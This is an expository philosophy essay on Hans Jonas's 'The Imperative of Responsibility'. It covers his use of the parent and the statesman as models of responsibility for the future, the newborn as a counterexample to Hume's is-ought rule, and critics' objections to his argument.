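# The parent and the statesman as models of responsibility for the future in Hans Jonas

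## Jonas's problem and his concept of responsibility

The philosopher Hans Jonas chose the parent and the statesman as his models, or paradigms, of responsibility for the future. Jonas (1903–1993) studied under Martin Heidegger, left Germany in 1933 and taught at the New School for Social Research in New York from 1955 to 1976. He set out the two models in *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), published in English as *The Imperative of Responsibility* in 1984. Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, recalls that the book resonated in Germany, where people were becoming aware of ecological and nuclear dangers, and that the environmental movement used it as a reference work but read it selectively. The underlying philosophical question is what living people could owe to people who do not yet exist, and why.

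### The reach of technology

In *Technology and Responsibility*, a lecture given in Los Angeles seven years before the book, Jonas (1972) argued that modern technology had changed the nature of human action and that ethics would have to change with it. He started from a chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that praises man for crossing the sea and ploughing an earth that remains "unwearied". Jonas took the lines as a record of how people long understood their power. In this view, farmers and fishermen could take what they needed without harming land or sea, and the human condition stayed the same as cities rose and fell.

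Ethics could then confine itself to dealings between people who lived at the same time. "Love thy neighbor" and the rule against using another person merely as a means both assume that the agent and the other person share a present. In Jonas's phrase, "the ethical universe is composed of contemporaries". Contemporaries can complain, sue, forgive or retaliate, and the results of an act arrive soon enough for them to do so. Ethics also demanded little knowledge. Kant thought that a person of ordinary intelligence could work out what is right as well as any philosopher, and nobody blamed a person for the remote effects of an act done with good intentions and proper thought.

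Jonas argues that modern technology upsets all of this. Its effects spread across the planet and across generations, and many are irreversible. They also accumulate, so later people act in a situation their predecessors never faced, and past experience gives them little guidance. The agent is usually a collective, so no single car journey measurably changes the atmosphere, but a century of driving and other fuel burning does. The knowledge needed to predict such effects lags behind the knowledge needed to cause them, and Jonas concluded that ignorance of the outcome is itself a reason for restraint.

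Jonas also saw a political difficulty. Elected governments respond to people who make their interests heard, but "the non-existent has no lobby, and the unborn are powerless". By the time future generations can complain, the people who harmed them will be dead.

Jonas contrasted old and new ethics in broad terms, but he knew of exceptions, and part of the book's first chapter discusses earlier forms of "future-oriented" ethics. Moser (2016), in *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit*, notes that Jonas credited Marxism with being the first to make responsibility for the historical future an ethical concern. These exceptions need not undermine his argument, because it depends only on the narrower claim that earlier thinkers had no occasion to treat humanity's continued existence as something people might destroy and so had to protect.

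### The imperative of responsibility

Jonas's answer is an imperative of responsibility, which he offered as a counterpart to Kant's categorical imperative. It requires people to act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He also worded it in three other ways. One forbids destroying the future possibility of such life, and another forbids compromising the conditions for humanity's indefinite continuation on earth. The most general requires people to include the "future wholeness of Man" in what they will in their present choices.

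Under Kant's test, a person must be able to will the principle of an action as a universal law without contradicting himself. Jonas pointed out that this test does not rule out the end of humanity, which he feared. The thought that humanity will one day end contains no contradiction, and a generation could consistently will its own happiness even if no later generations would exist as a result. Since logic alone does not establish that humanity ought to continue, Jonas concluded that the ultimate ground of his rule had to be metaphysical, based on an account of what exists and what is good about its existing.

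Jonas also differs from Kant in addressing his imperative to public policy rather than to the individual, since private conduct rarely has effects on the relevant scale. The imperative is therefore closer to the statesman's work than to the parent's, although Jonas later treats the parent as the original case of responsibility.

By "genuine" human life, Jonas means more than survival. Oliveira (2012), in *Por que uma ética do futuro precisa de uma fundamentação ontológica*, interprets the aim as leaving future people able to make their own choices, not setting their rules in advance. Theis is less satisfied because he finds that Jonas's various expressions for true or authentic humanity give only an outline. He wonders whether the biblical picture of man as made in God's image underlies them.

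Because forecasts about new technology are often doubtful, Jonas added the rule that we should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one, since nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity.

### Three distinctions

Once human action reaches so far ahead, responsibility moves to the center of ethics, "where it has never stood before", as Jonas (1981) wrote in *The Concept of Responsibility*. Ethics then needs an account of responsibility. Jonas describes it as care for another being that one recognises as a duty, and that turns into worry when the other is in danger. The underlying question is what will happen to that being if I do not look after it. He reaches this idea through several distinctions near the start of the book's fourth chapter.

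**Answering for a deed and being responsible for someone.** A driver who backs into a parked car has to answer to the owner for the damage. This responsibility is for a past deed and, as Moser explains, presupposes that the driver actively caused the damage and that the link between deed and result is close enough to be clear. Suppose the same driver sets out on an icy road with a child in the back seat. Nothing has gone wrong, so the driver has nothing to answer for. But the child's safety depends on how the driver drives, and this dependence already obliges the driver to slow down.

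Jonas puts forward-looking responsibility at the centre of his theory. The object of this responsibility lies outside the agent but within the range of the agent's power, and either depends on that power or is threatened by it. Moser calls the result a reversal of the traditional picture, in which subjects had to justify themselves before God, the ruler or the law. For Jonas, the powerful have to justify themselves before the weak, and their responsibility grows with their power. He makes the point by reversing Kant's saying that you can because you ought. Jonas holds that you ought because you are already acting, and that you are acting because you can.

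In a note to the 1981 essay, Jonas explains that the forward-looking sense of responsibility anticipates the backward-looking one, because whoever has charge of something now will later have to answer for what he did or failed to do. The backward-looking sense alone is of little use for the distant future, however. Blaming someone requires an identifiable culprit and a traceable result, and pollution that does its damage two generations later may have neither. Forward-looking responsibility, which concerns what people still have to do or leave undone, can begin before anyone has established who caused what.

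Tying responsibility to power raises the question of how far responsibility extends. Moser contrasts Jonas with Robert Spaemann, a philosopher who drew on medieval Christian thought and arranged responsibility in widening circles, with children, partners and parents nearest and neighbours further out. In that tradition only God is responsible for the world as a whole, and Spaemann thought that people who assume unlimited responsibility overburden themselves and put themselves in God's place. Moser answers on Jonas's behalf that once people can no longer count on God or history to put things right, the task falls to them. Humanity together has enormous power, even though each individual may have very little. This explains why somebody must take charge of the future but not who, which is one reason why a theory that begins with vulnerable beings also needs a figure who holds political power.

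**Reciprocal and non-reciprocal duties.** Two neighbours who take turns driving their children to school have reciprocal duties. Each owes the other a turn because the other drives too, so if one stops, the other may stop. A passer-by who sees a toddler heading for a canal has a non-reciprocal duty to step in. The toddler has done nothing for the passer-by and may never do anything, but this does not weaken the duty. Responsibility in Jonas's sense is non-reciprocal, so he can extend it to beings that could never bargain with us, including animals and the rest of living nature.

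Theis points out that Jonas grants a general mutuality among human beings, since anyone who is responsible for somebody is also, at some time, somebody else's responsibility. A mother was once a child in someone's care and may need care again when she is old. Her duty to her own child does not depend on receiving that care, but she still belongs to a network of people who care for one another at different times. The living share no such network with people of the distant future, whom we can affect but who cannot be responsible for us.

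Jonas distinguishes contractual from natural responsibility. A babysitter who agrees to look after a child from seven until eleven has a contractual responsibility, which begins with the agreement, covers what the agreement covers and ends when the parents come home. The parents have a natural responsibility, which exists without anyone's consent and does not end at a set hour. Contractual responsibility gets its binding force from the agreement, while natural responsibility gets it from what Jonas calls the *Selbstgültigkeit der Sache*, roughly the validity that the matter has in its own right.

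According to Moser, Jonas says that someone who breaks a freely made agreement has violated a duty, but he declines to call this irresponsible. Ordinary cases support him to some extent. A decorator who fails to turn up has broken a contract, but a babysitter who walks out at nine has done something worse, because the child is left alone in the house. The babysitter example also shows that the distinction between natural and contractual responsibility does not fully match the one between non-reciprocal and reciprocal duties. The parents pay the babysitter, but the child gives nothing in return. A person can therefore agree to care for someone who has agreed to nothing and owes nothing. This matters for the statesman, who also chooses the task.

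### Duties to people who do not exist yet

Many everyday duties rest on either an exchange or a right. A colleague who covers a shift expects the favour back, and a lender has a right to repayment. Neither basis seems to apply to our duties to people who will live two hundred years from now.

Responsibility for future people cannot rest on exchange, because living people can preserve or ruin the conditions of later lives, but later people can neither reward nor punish them for it. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021), which reconstructs Jonas's argument, contrasts him on this point with the political philosopher John Rawls and with Karl-Otto Apel, who based ethics on the conditions of rational discussion. On the article's reading, both still assume something like a mutual relation between present and future generations, while Jonas does not rely on one.

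Rights are the harder case. A right needs someone who has it, and Jonas accepts that a being which does not exist has no claim to come into existence. In a passage that Theis quotes, he concedes that a duty towards such beings is far from easy to justify in theory and perhaps impossible to justify without religion. A defender of rights can reply that the people of 2200 will have rights once they are alive, and that whoever buries leaking waste today will then have violated them, much as someone who hides a bomb with a very long fuse wrongs a victim born after it was laid.

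The reply has some force, and it may well be enough for harm to people who will exist anyway. But it fails in the case that worried Jonas most, where no one is born after a certain date. The last generations would then have infringed no one's rights by ending the human line, so a theory built only on rights gives no grounds for objection. Jonas therefore held that the foundation had to be "independent of any idea of a right and therefore also of a reciprocity".

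Jonas therefore looked for a duty that people already accept and that involves no exchange, and he found it in parents' care for their children. A baby has promised nothing and can enforce nothing, yet hardly anyone thinks its parents owe it less for that reason. If this duty is real, a lack of reciprocity cannot by itself rule out duties to future generations. This removes an objection to such duties but does not prove that they exist. Jonas needs a further argument to move from parents' duties to a living child to duties towards people who do not yet exist.

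In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas follows these distinctions with a part of the chapter headed "Parent and Statesman as Eminent Paradigms". The parent represents natural responsibility and is also the archetype, the original case on which Jonas models the rest. The statesman is a political leader who seeks power and takes on the care of a whole community. Nobody has to become a statesman, so *Technology, Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, described this second responsibility as "supererogatory or self-chosen", where supererogatory means beyond what duty requires.

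Jonas supports his choice and use of these two figures in very different ways. He compares the roles and finds that both responsibilities are total, continuous and directed towards the future. He takes examples of statesmanship from political history. He appeals to the single case of a newborn child, where he thinks anyone who looks will see the duty. He also offers a metaphysical argument that, according to Chernilo (2017) in *Responsibility*, starts from the claim that there are objective grounds for preferring being to non-being.

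## What the parent and the statesman share, and where they differ

Jonas places the parent and the statesman at opposite ends of a range, in a passage quoted in *A teoria da responsabilidade de Hans Jonas como resposta ética aos problemas* (Moreira, 2014). The statesman's responsibility comes from free choice, while the parent's comes from the least free of natural relations. Yet Jonas says that these two have the most in common with each other, and that together they can teach us the most about the nature of responsibility.

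Because the parent and the statesman differ in almost every other way, the features they share probably belong to responsibility itself and not just to families or politics. However, Jonas also discusses a ship's captain and a doctor, who lack some of these features but are still responsible. The comparison therefore shows what complete responsibility looks like. It cannot show that every responsibility has this form, or that anyone has such a responsibility towards people who do not exist yet.

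### How the two responsibilities begin

Parents acquire their natural responsibility by having a child, even one they did not plan. They look after one or a few children, whom they know individually, and strong natural feeling usually helps them do it.

The statesman, by contrast, has to want the job. He seeks power in order to have responsibility, as Glück (2006) explains in *El principio de responsabilidad*. Most members of his community are strangers to him, and many are adults who were running their own lives before he took office. He reaches them through laws and officials.

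Real politicians also want fame, money or the pleasure of giving orders, but a minister who ran for office out of vanity is still responsible for the water supply. Once in office, the statesman has duties as binding as a parent's. The Claremont Review of Books called the statesman's responsibility "supererogatory", meaning beyond what duty requires, but the word fits only the decision to seek office.

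Jonas also sees a likeness between what the parent and the statesman feel. Moreira cites his remark that it is hard, perhaps impossible, to take responsibility for something one does not love. Parents usually love their child from the start. A statesman cannot love several million people individually, but he can be attached to the community he grew up in and feel solidarity with its members. However, this attachment tends to stop at the border, while Jonas's imperative concerns humanity. For example, a government may care very well for its own people while shipping its toxic waste to a poorer country.

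### What the two roles have in common

Before comparing the parent and the statesman, Jonas sets aside the artist as a model of responsibility. A sculptor may give up money, sleep and friendships to finish a work, and we might say that she is responsible for it. But Jonas (2006), in *O princípio responsabilidade*, the Brazilian edition of the book, puts the artist's "responsibility" in quotation marks, apparently because he has just argued that people are responsible first of all for other people, who can themselves bear responsibility. A sculpture cannot bear any, and nothing can go well or badly for it. It matters because of the people who see it. If a museum guard can save either a painting or a visitor's child from a fire, almost everyone would think he should save the child without hesitating.

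The first feature that parent and statesman share is totality, meaning their responsibility covers every side of its object's life, from survival to the good life. A swimming teacher only has to keep a child from drowning and teach her to swim, but the child's parents have to see to her food and health, and later to her speech, manners, schooling and character, and they care whether she is happy. Jonas, as quoted by Moreira, says the object of parental responsibility is the child as a whole and all its possibilities.

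The statesman's responsibility is equally broad. He has to keep the community safe and fed, but also see that it has working courts and schools and that its members can live decently. Aristotle said something similar of the city, that it comes into being for the sake of life and continues for the sake of the good life.

The two roles also meet in practice, mainly in education. Parents who teach a child to speak pass on the language of a whole people, along with its customs and rules. Jonas concludes that bringing up a child is always partly political, even in the most private home. The state takes part in the same task when it runs schools. Glück quotes Jonas's observation that states of every kind, capitalist or socialist, liberal or authoritarian, have taken over more and more of what parents used to do and have become increasingly paternalistic in their effects. In the extreme case of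 a fully collectivised society, the rulers would raise the children themselves.

Parents and the state both educate children, for example by teaching them to read. This overlap is good evidence that the two responsibilities are related, since here they have the same object. But it does not extend to adults, so a state that tells forty-year-olds what to read is not doing something parents also do.

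The second shared feature is continuity. Jonas writes that neither parents nor governments can take a break from their responsibility, because the life in their care goes on and keeps having new needs. Parents can hire a babysitter and a prime minister can go on vacation, but each must make sure that someone is in charge while they are away.

Continuity also means taking account of the object's past and future, which the captain and the doctor, two of Jonas's examples, do not have to do. In Moreira's account, the captain has to carry his passengers safely across the water, but where they came from and where they go after landing are not his concern. The doctor's responsibility for a patient ends with the treatment and does not extend to the other joys and sorrows of the life he has saved. Jonas calls such responsibilities partial. Someone with a total responsibility has to proceed "historically",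 as Jonas puts it, asking what happened before, what comes next, and how the present fits into the whole of a life.

For parents, this history is the child's biography. A mother who finds that her son has started to steal will think about what has changed for him recently and what sort of man he may become. For the statesman, it is the history of a community that existed long before him and has an identity to preserve. A government that wants to close the last mine in a mining town is dealing with wages, but also with the identity the town has had for a century.

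Jonas's comparison does not bring out a difference in how long parents and statesmen hold their responsibility. The same two parents usually look after a child from birth to adulthood, while an elected politician may have four years. In politics, the office therefore provides most of the continuity, and a statesman has to care about results that will appear under his successors, who may get the credit for them.

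The third feature, future-directedness, goes beyond ordinary foresight, such as the captain's when he checks the weather. Parents and statesmen have to look past present needs to what the child or the community may become, including what they can neither foresee nor control. A father who teaches his daughter to read cannot know which books she will choose or what she will make of them. He is still responsible for her future, and much of that responsibility is to leave her able to decide things he would not have thought of.

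### A community does not grow up

The parent and the statesman differ in the goal of their care. Parents have the definite goal of raising the child to be an adult who can take responsibility in turn. Their task ends when that happens, though their affection and worry may continue. They also know roughly how a child grows up, since they have done it themselves and have seen others do it.

A political community has no adulthood to reach. Jonas denies that history is comparable to the growth of an organism, and he treats the "youth" and "old age" of nations as metaphors. Nobody has watched a series of communities mature and learned the normal stages. A community also contains babies, adults and old people at any moment, so the community as a whole is never a child. The statesman's task therefore never ends as a parent's does, and he hands it over unfinished.

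This limit protects the people who are alive now. Parents can make a child practise the piano for the sake of the adult she will be, and she is the one who will benefit. A ruler who asks one generation to suffer for a perfect society later is asking them to suffer for other people's benefit, and he does not know that this society will come. Jonas distrusted anyone who claimed to know of "a goal of history, for which all of the past was but a preparation", in words quoted in *Aristotelian Perspectives For Post-modern Reason (i)*. He also complained, in a passage that Glück quotes, that the modern belief in a coming heaven on earth strips everything earlier of its own value and turns it into a means.

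A statesman who does not know where history is going still has to act for the future, and Jonas used two historical figures to ask what kind of knowledge he can have. Philip II ruled Macedonia from 359 to 336 BC and made it the leading power in Greece while the Greek city-states were weakening one another in war. Jonas presents him as an example of recognising an opportunity without knowing the future. Philip could see that his neighbours were divided and his army was strong, and he acted. This required good judgement about the present but no theory of where history was heading. He could not have foreseen that his son Alexander would conquer Persia or that Greek would become a common language as far away as Egypt.

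This kind of knowledge was enough while life changed slowly. The best thing a lawgiver could then leave his great-grandchildren was a stable constitution. Moreira quotes Jonas as saying that the only concern for later generations was to repeat the foundations laid by the first.

Lenin, by contrast, launched the revolution of 1917 on the Marxist theory that history moves through class struggle towards a classless society. According to Glück, Jonas thought this was probably the first time a statesman could have the distant future in view, at least in the abstract, and so would also have to answer for it. Jonas thought that Lenin, whatever he got wrong, was right that his action would change the course of events for generations, and towards a goal he had chosen.

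The second half of that judgement now looks mistaken. The Soviet Union did shape the rest of the century, but it broke up in 1991 without having produced a classless society. Lenin foresaw how large the effect would be but misjudged where it would lead, which is dangerous in someone who claims to act for the future. Marx had also expected revolution in advanced industrial countries, and Russia was mostly rural, so Lenin's choice of when and where to act did not follow from the theory. Jonas treats this as the problem of a self-fulfilling theory. If enough people join a revolution because they believe it is coming, the prediction may come true, but that does not prove that they understood history.

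A less ambitious kind of forecasting starts from known causes. For example, an education ministry can use this year's births to estimate fairly well how many children will start school in five or six years. Glück notes that Jonas connected such forecasts with the growing power of the state, because a government that controls more of society can plan further ahead. Beyond the near future, Jonas thought the only certainty was change. Chernilo adds that, in Jonas's view, people may no longer postpone a problem on the assumption that science will solve it in the meantime.

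Jonas's rule of giving more weight to the bad forecast applies here too. He wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", and he thought it unjust to mock those who raised the alarm if things later turned out well.

Even a statesman who cannot see far ahead has a minimum duty, which in Jonas's view is to keep future statecraft possible. Whatever else later people need, they will need to be able to deal with their own problems, and nobody may leave them unable to do so. This duty is the political counterpart of bringing up a child to be responsible, except that the statesman has to fulfil it again for each generation. Emptying an aquifer leaves a government's successors with fewer choices, while destroying the courts and the civil service leaves them with nobody to carry out the choices they make.

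The duty can also serve as a test of Jonas's own example. The Bolsheviks dissolved the elected Constituent Assembly in January 1918 and later banned rival parties. They were acting for a distant future, but they took away most people's chance to have any say in it, which should count heavily against them under Jonas's minimum duty.

The duty gives little guidance in ordinary politics, because it does not rule out the many bad policies that a later government could reverse. It also offers little help when the living disagree about who should make the sacrifices that caution requires. Chernilo asks what Jonas could tell people who cannot lead a decent life now and may only be able to get one by using up resources that later generations would want. A parent of one child never faces this question, but a statesman faces it all the time because he is responsible for many people whose interests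 conflict.

### Are citizens like children?

The most common objection to the comparison is that citizens are not infants. Richard Wolin, a historian who wrote about Jonas in *Heidegger's Children*, called Jonas's ethics paternalistic and anti-democratic. Shinagawa (2012), in *Why and How Has Hans Jonas Been “Welcomed” in Japan?*, reports the charge and a reply by William LaFleur, a scholar of Japanese religion and bioethics. Wolin believed Jonas extended the parent-child relation to other human relationships and wanted statesmen to be the parents of their people. LaFleur answered that nothing in Jonas's book applies the relation to human beings in general. He thought Jonas was looking for an exception to the rule that autonomy comes first, and small children are an obvious one, since they have no autonomy yet and somebody has to decide for them.

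LaFleur's reply deals with the general charge but only partly with the one about statesmen, because Jonas does compare statesmen to parents, and LaFleur conceded that the comparison could mislead. The difficulty comes from the totality of the responsibility. Parents are responsible for every side of a child's life, and they may also overrule the child on most of them. If the statesman's responsibility is equally broad, it can seem that his authority should be too.

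Broad responsibility for people's lives does not by itself include the right to command them. A government can be responsible for whether its citizens have access to doctors without having the right to force adults to see one. Parents have both the responsibility and the right only because a child cannot yet judge for itself. Jonas's own contrasts support this distinction, since he describes the statesman's people as independent from the start and denies that a community is on its way to adulthood. But he does not firmly separate responsibility from the right to command, which a theory that compares rulers with parents needs to do.

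The charge of paternalism also depends on whom the statesman is protecting. Paternalism means overruling people for their own good. When a government stops a factory from burying waste that will poison the groundwater in eighty years, it restrains the owners for the sake of others, just as it does when it forbids them to poison their neighbours. In Jonas's main case, the people who resemble the infant are future people, who depend on us completely and, as he said in 1972, have no lobby. Living citizens are more like the other adults in the house. This answers much of the charge of paternalism, but it leaves open who decides what must be done for the future, and Jonas is more vulnerable on that point.

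In the fifth chapter, Jonas asks whether capitalism or Marxism is better equipped to handle the dangers of technology, and he sees several advantages in Marxism. A planned economy can aim at needs instead of profits, and a government with total power can push through measures that voters would reject. Communism also encourages an ascetic morality, and Glück explains that its equality would make sacrifices easier to accept, since nobody would suspect that they served the privileged. On Glück's reading, Jonas proposes a deception in which an elite knows that austerity is needed to prevent disaster while everyone else believes they are still working for utopia. The statesman most resembles a parent here, because he deceives people for their own good, as a parent might deceive a child.

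Chernilo reads these pages (147–151 in the English edition) as supporting a "benevolent technocracy", though he does not think Jonas wanted open dictatorship. Jonas doubted that democracies could restrain themselves, because elections and markets so strongly reward short-term thinking, and he was prepared to accept rule by experts as a lesser evil. Chernilo finds this hard to reconcile with Jonas's experience of Nazi Germany. He also sees a conflict within the theory. If we owe future people the chance to govern themselves, self-government must be very valuable, and Jonas should not have given up on it so quickly for people alive today.

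Jonas's praise of Marxism was provisional, however, a word the Brazilian edition uses in the heading of his verdict. When he turned from Marxism in the abstract to existing communist states, he found that they too chased output and profit. He also found that world communism would not stop one region from enriching itself at another's expense, and that Marxists worshipped technology and were tempted by utopia. The Claremont Review of Books contrasted the advantages "on paper" with irresponsible regimes in practice. Even the deception would probably have failed by Jonas's own account, since he doubted that enthusiasm for utopia could turn into lasting enthusiasm for austerity.

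So Jonas did not recommend communist government. But his doubts are mostly about whether such regimes would use their power well, and a critic may think that nobody should have that much power, however well they use it. Jonas comes nearer to this worry later in the chapter, when he discusses how despotism demoralises people and connects political freedom with civic morality. He also treats economic exploitation as demoralising and regards free political systems as compromises.

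The minimum duty Jonas sets out supports the same conclusion and provides a better argument than the one he used. People who have lived for decades under rulers who lie to them and decide everything for them get little practice in taking responsibility, so a total government tends to erode the ability that future statecraft will need. The unborn have no vote in either a democracy or a dictatorship, but in a democracy the people who care about them can at least organise, publish forecasts and appoint an official to speak for future generations.

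Glück raises the different objection that Jonas's statesman may no longer have the power the theory gives him. Jonas wrote when welfare states and planned economies both seemed able to steer society, and he assumed they would continue to. By 2006, Glück argued, financial globalisation had weakened governments of every kind, partly because new technology let money move across borders faster than any state could control it. He mentions two possible successors. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas wanted to move the tasks of the welfare state up to bodies such as the European Union, while Peter Sloterdijk expected people to organise in small groups. Glück thinks the responsibility could pass to whoever organises society next or spread among several actors, though he observes that international bodies have so far talked more than they have acted.

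Jonas partly answers this by tying responsibility to power. If a company or an international body gains the power that a government has lost, it gains the responsibility as well. But its responsibility is usually partial, like the captain's. A bank answers for its deposits and a shipping company for its cargo, and neither has to consider the future of the community as a whole. When power moves from governments to such organisations, decisions that affect the distant future may fall to people whose job does not include considering it.

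## The newborn child and the step to future generations

Jonas returns to the parent at the end of the fourth chapter of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, under the heading "Parent-Child Relation: The Archetype of Responsibility", this time without comparing the parent to anyone else. He asks the reader to look at a newborn baby, and uses this example to argue against the view, held by many modern moral philosophers, that no "ought" follows from an "is".

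### The rule and the counterexample

The rule goes back to David Hume, who complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality moved from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. For example, the fact that a mushroom is poisonous does not imply that I ought not to serve it to my guests. I also have to assume that I ought not to poison them. Farrell (2010), who defends Jonas in the dissertation *Deriving “Ought” from “Is”*, calls the rule "Hume's Guillotine". The rule threatens Jonas's whole project because he wants to base duties on an account of what exists.

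Jonas's general answer is that the rule depends on a particular picture of nature. According to the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility*, he traces this picture to Descartes, who located all purpose and value in the mind and regarded nature as only matter in motion. If nature contains no value, we cannot derive what we ought to do from a description of it. But Jonas considers this picture a metaphysical claim that no experiment has established.

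This answer shows that Hume's defenders may have metaphysical commitments of their own, but not that Jonas's are better. Hume's point is also partly logical, and that part holds whatever nature is like. If life is good in itself, a full description of nature could include that value as a premise, but someone first has to show that it is.

Jonas's other answer is a counterexample. One exception is enough to refute a universal rule, and on pages 130–131 of the English edition he offers the newborn. His reasoning has four steps:

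1. A newborn exists.
2. It is alive but helpless, and it will soon die if nobody looks after it.
3. Other people have the power to keep it alive, usually its parents but otherwise whoever is there.
4. Its mere breathing already addresses a demand to these people, that they take care of it.

A follower of Hume will say that the fourth step needs a further premise, such as that people ought to help the helpless when they can. Jonas thinks it needs none. "Look and you know", he writes. On his view, a woman who finds a baby on her doorstep sees the demand to help it directly, without applying a principle. A chemist could describe the same baby as a collection of molecules without mentioning a demand, but Jonas would say that the description was incomplete. The two sides therefore disagree less about logic than about what a complete description of a baby includes.

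### What the newborn can prove

The example is persuasive partly because it combines the claims that people feel a duty to the baby, that they have this duty whether or not they feel it, and that the duty follows from the facts about the baby alone.

The claim about feeling is psychological, and it mattered to Jonas because he held that an ethical theory has to explain what moves people to act as well as what justifies the duty. For Kant, that motive was reverence for the moral law. Jonas thought that reverence, even for a living being, could leave a person passive, and that only a feeling of responsibility would make the person act for that being's sake. Parents usually have this feeling without effort. In a passage Farrell quotes, Jonas says that through the care of children "nature has educated us in advance" for responsibilities that instinct does not support.

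However, some people may feel nothing when they see a newborn. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* argues that even one such person would deprive Jonas's theory of universal validity. This objection would be decisive if the theory required everyone to have the feeling, but Moser quotes Jonas as saying only that the ability to feel such claims is "presumably" a general human potential. Illness, exhaustion or selfishness can block that potential. A mother with severe postnatal depression may feel nothing for her baby, but nobody concludes that she may leave it unfed.

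Her case supports the claim that the duty holds whether or not anyone feels it. Jonas's own, harsher examples are societies that required parents to abandon infants or sacrifice their firstborn. He says that people there were deaf to the baby's demand, or that other demands drowned it out, but that it was no less valid.

Most readers will agree that those parents wronged their children. But Jonas can say little to someone who disagrees, except to look again. If he then blames selfishness or dullness whenever someone fails to see the demand, no observation could count against his view.

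To refute Hume, Jonas must show that the duty to care for a newborn follows from the facts alone, and the example does not show this. A utilitarian would feed the baby because suffering is bad, and a Christian because God commands love of one's neighbour. Both accept the duty as fully as Jonas does, but they derive it from a general principle combined with the facts. The newborn is therefore a weak counterexample to Hume's rule, even though nearly everyone accepts the duty. To show that the duty comes from the baby's existence itself, Jonas has to argue separately that being alive already has value.

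### From a living child to people who do not exist

Even if Jonas were right about the newborn, he would still have to show that the duty to care for it extends to future generations. The newborn is present, whereas nobody can look at the people of 2300 and know what to do. Moser reads the newborn as a metaphor for everyone who has no voice, including future generations and nature. This metaphor can help people imagine a duty to future generations, but it cannot establish that they have one.

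Jonas finds something of the future in the newborn itself, which he says unites "being already there" with "being-not-yet" because it exists but still has to become able to look after itself. A father who saves for his baby daughter's education is acting for an adult who does not exist yet. But that adult will grow out of a child who is alive now, which is not true of anyone who will live in 2300.

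The gap between the newborn and future generations is fairly easy to close for people who will be born anyway. A couple expecting a baby in March should repair the broken stairs in January, and it would be strange to say that they have no reason to do so until the birth. This reasoning does not apply if nobody is born at all, the case that worried Jonas most. Parents have to care for the children they have, but this does not oblige anyone to have children, and a couple who decide against it neglect no child. If every couple decided the same, humanity would die out without any parent having failed in a duty.

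### The duty that humanity exist

Jonas closes this gap with a metaphysical argument that starts from the question of whether being is better than nothingness. As *Responsibility to Others in the Future* reconstructs his answer, nothingness cannot have any properties, so only being can have value. Being can also contain bad things, but Jonas calls the capacity for value "the value of all values" and concludes that a world in which things can be good or bad is better than no world. A pessimist would not accept this, because an empty world contains no suffering, and Jonas does not explain why the possibility of good should outweigh the risk of misery.

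He then looks for something in the world that is good in itself and finds it in life. A stone remains a stone without doing anything, but an organism has to keep taking in food to stay alive, so it has a purpose of its own, which is to go on living. Jonas regards having purposes as good in itself. Chernilo quotes him as saying that we "must postulate this as an ontological axiom", since anyone who argued against all purposes would be pursuing a purpose. This argument shows that people cannot avoid having purposes, but not that purposes are good. Jonas is right to call the premise an axiom, because he assumes it without proving it.

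Jonas argues that whatever is good in itself has a claim to exist, and that this claim becomes a duty when someone can recognise it and act on it. As far as we know, only human beings can do this, so only they can bear responsibility. If they died out, responsibility would disappear from the world. Jonas concludes that the possibility of responsibility "is of all objects of responsibility the first". Those who bear responsibility today must therefore make sure that there will be others to bear it later.

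If the argument works, it no longer matters that future people cannot claim anything from us, because the duty comes from the responsibility that living people already have. Jonas says that, strictly speaking, we are responsible to the "Idea of Man", his name for what makes human existence obligatory, and not to future individuals. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher criticised this idea in 1983 as unclear. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* answers him by interpreting it as the idea of a being that exists as a bearer of responsibility, which fits the argument well and makes the idea much more definite.

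The Idea of Man also determines how future people should be able to live. *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life’s Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas’ Philosophical Biology* (Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux, 2020) distinguishes a duty concerning the existence of future people from a duty concerning their condition. Their condition includes their well-being and their capacity to be "truly human", and Jonas puts the capacity first. Suppose a future government kept everyone content with a drug that also removed all concern for other people. Its subjects might be happier than we are, but Jonas would say we had failed in our duty if we had made such a world possible. He wrote that the most important thing for the time being was to "keep open the horizon of possibilities".

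The duty to ensure that humanity continues falls on humanity as a whole, so no particular couple has to have children for the sake of the Idea of Man. Jonas says that people seldom notice this duty because the instinct of procreation normally leads them to fulfil it. It would become urgent only if too few children were being born or the conditions for human life were failing. It does not require a particular population size, since a few million responsible people could fulfil it as well as ten billion.

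The most doubtful step in Jonas's argument is from having responsibility to having a duty to ensure that responsibility continues to exist. A woman who makes a promise has to keep it, but she does not have to ensure that people will still make promises after her death. Firefighters are valuable because there are fires, and a town that never had fires would lose nothing by having no firefighters. If responsibility is valuable only because it protects vulnerable beings, the case for preserving it is less clear than Jonas suggests, because humans cause much of the danger he wants to protect nature from. His conclusion follows only if the existence of responsible beings is good in itself.

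Burckhart (2012), in *Ethik der Verantwortung*, suspects that this argument is circular. In his view, one can derive a duty to take responsibility from human nature only by first including responsibility in the description of that nature. Jonas can reply that the capacity for responsibility is a fact about people and that he derives only the duty to preserve it. But he still has to explain why the capacity is valuable, and the axiom about purposes does not single out this capacity.

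Jonas also has to explain why human life should come before other life. Farrell quotes the philosopher Richard Bernstein, who could not see what justified the move from preserving organic life to preserving human existence above all. Jonas answers that only humans can bear responsibility. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that he never explains why other animals cannot rise above their own interests, and warns of a "dogmatic humanism". Elephants, for example, help look after one another's calves. Jonas could reply that an elephant that abandons a calf has not acted irresponsibly, whereas a human who abandons a baby has.

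This reply is plausible, but it makes the duty depend on a claim about animals that could be false. Jonas himself wrote only that man is the sole bearer of responsibility "known to us". If another species could bear it too, responsibility would survive human extinction, and Jonas would need a different reason why humanity in particular must continue.

### What is left for the parent and the statesman

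Given this argument, Jonas does not need the parent or the statesman to prove that humanity ought to continue. But his metaphysics could be consistent and still false, and the newborn serves as evidence for it. If people really see that a helpless life makes a claim on them, a theory on which life has value in itself can explain what they see. This support is reasonable but limited, because utilitarians and Christians can explain the same experience.

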